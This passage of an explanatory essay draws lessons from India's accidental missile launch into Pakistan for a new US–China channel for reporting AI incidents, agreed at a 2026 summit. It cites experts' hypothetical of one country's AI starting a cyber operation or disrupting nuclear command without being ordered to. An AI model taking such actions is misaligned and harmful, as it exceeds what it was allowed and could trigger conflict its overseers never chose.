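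War was avoided because Pakistan held back. Its air force had tracked the missile, only one was fired and it didn't explode, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but stopped because its assessment suggested that something was wrong. If the report is accurate, people judging odd information prevented a retaliation that the hotline should have prevented. They might have judged differently in May 2025, when the countries were fighting and India reportedly fired missiles of this type at Pakistani air bases.

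To warn Pakistan by phone before the missile crashed, an Indian officer would have had to notice the launch, get permission and reach the right person within seven minutes, which would have been difficult. But Pakistan didn't decide whether to retaliate until after the crash, so even a call half an hour later would have been valuable. The two countries could make a timely call more likely by extending the duty to notify to every missile that crosses the border, and by letting the officer on duty make the call without first asking a minister.

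Pakistan would still have needed a reason to believe the call, because a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim it was an accident. Evidence such as the missile's flight data or a joint investigation would have helped. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India did not agree.

### The new channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are trying to set up something similar for AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and the work on military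 communication. No signed memorandum seems to have been published by early December.

American and Chinese experts had asked for this kind of preparation shortly before the summit. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they describe a case where one country's AI starts a cyber operation against the other or disrupts its nuclear command network. The other government might then have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A channel would let the first government say it had not ordered the act, though it would have to find this out within the same few minutes.

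Neither the United States nor China has published a definition of an "AI incident". A program that attacks a network by itself would presumably count, but an American search of a Chinese ship prompted by a chatbot's answer might not, because people ordered the search. The United States also could not have told China about the chatbot's involvement until it knew of it, and in the real episode American commanders found out only shortly before the boarding.
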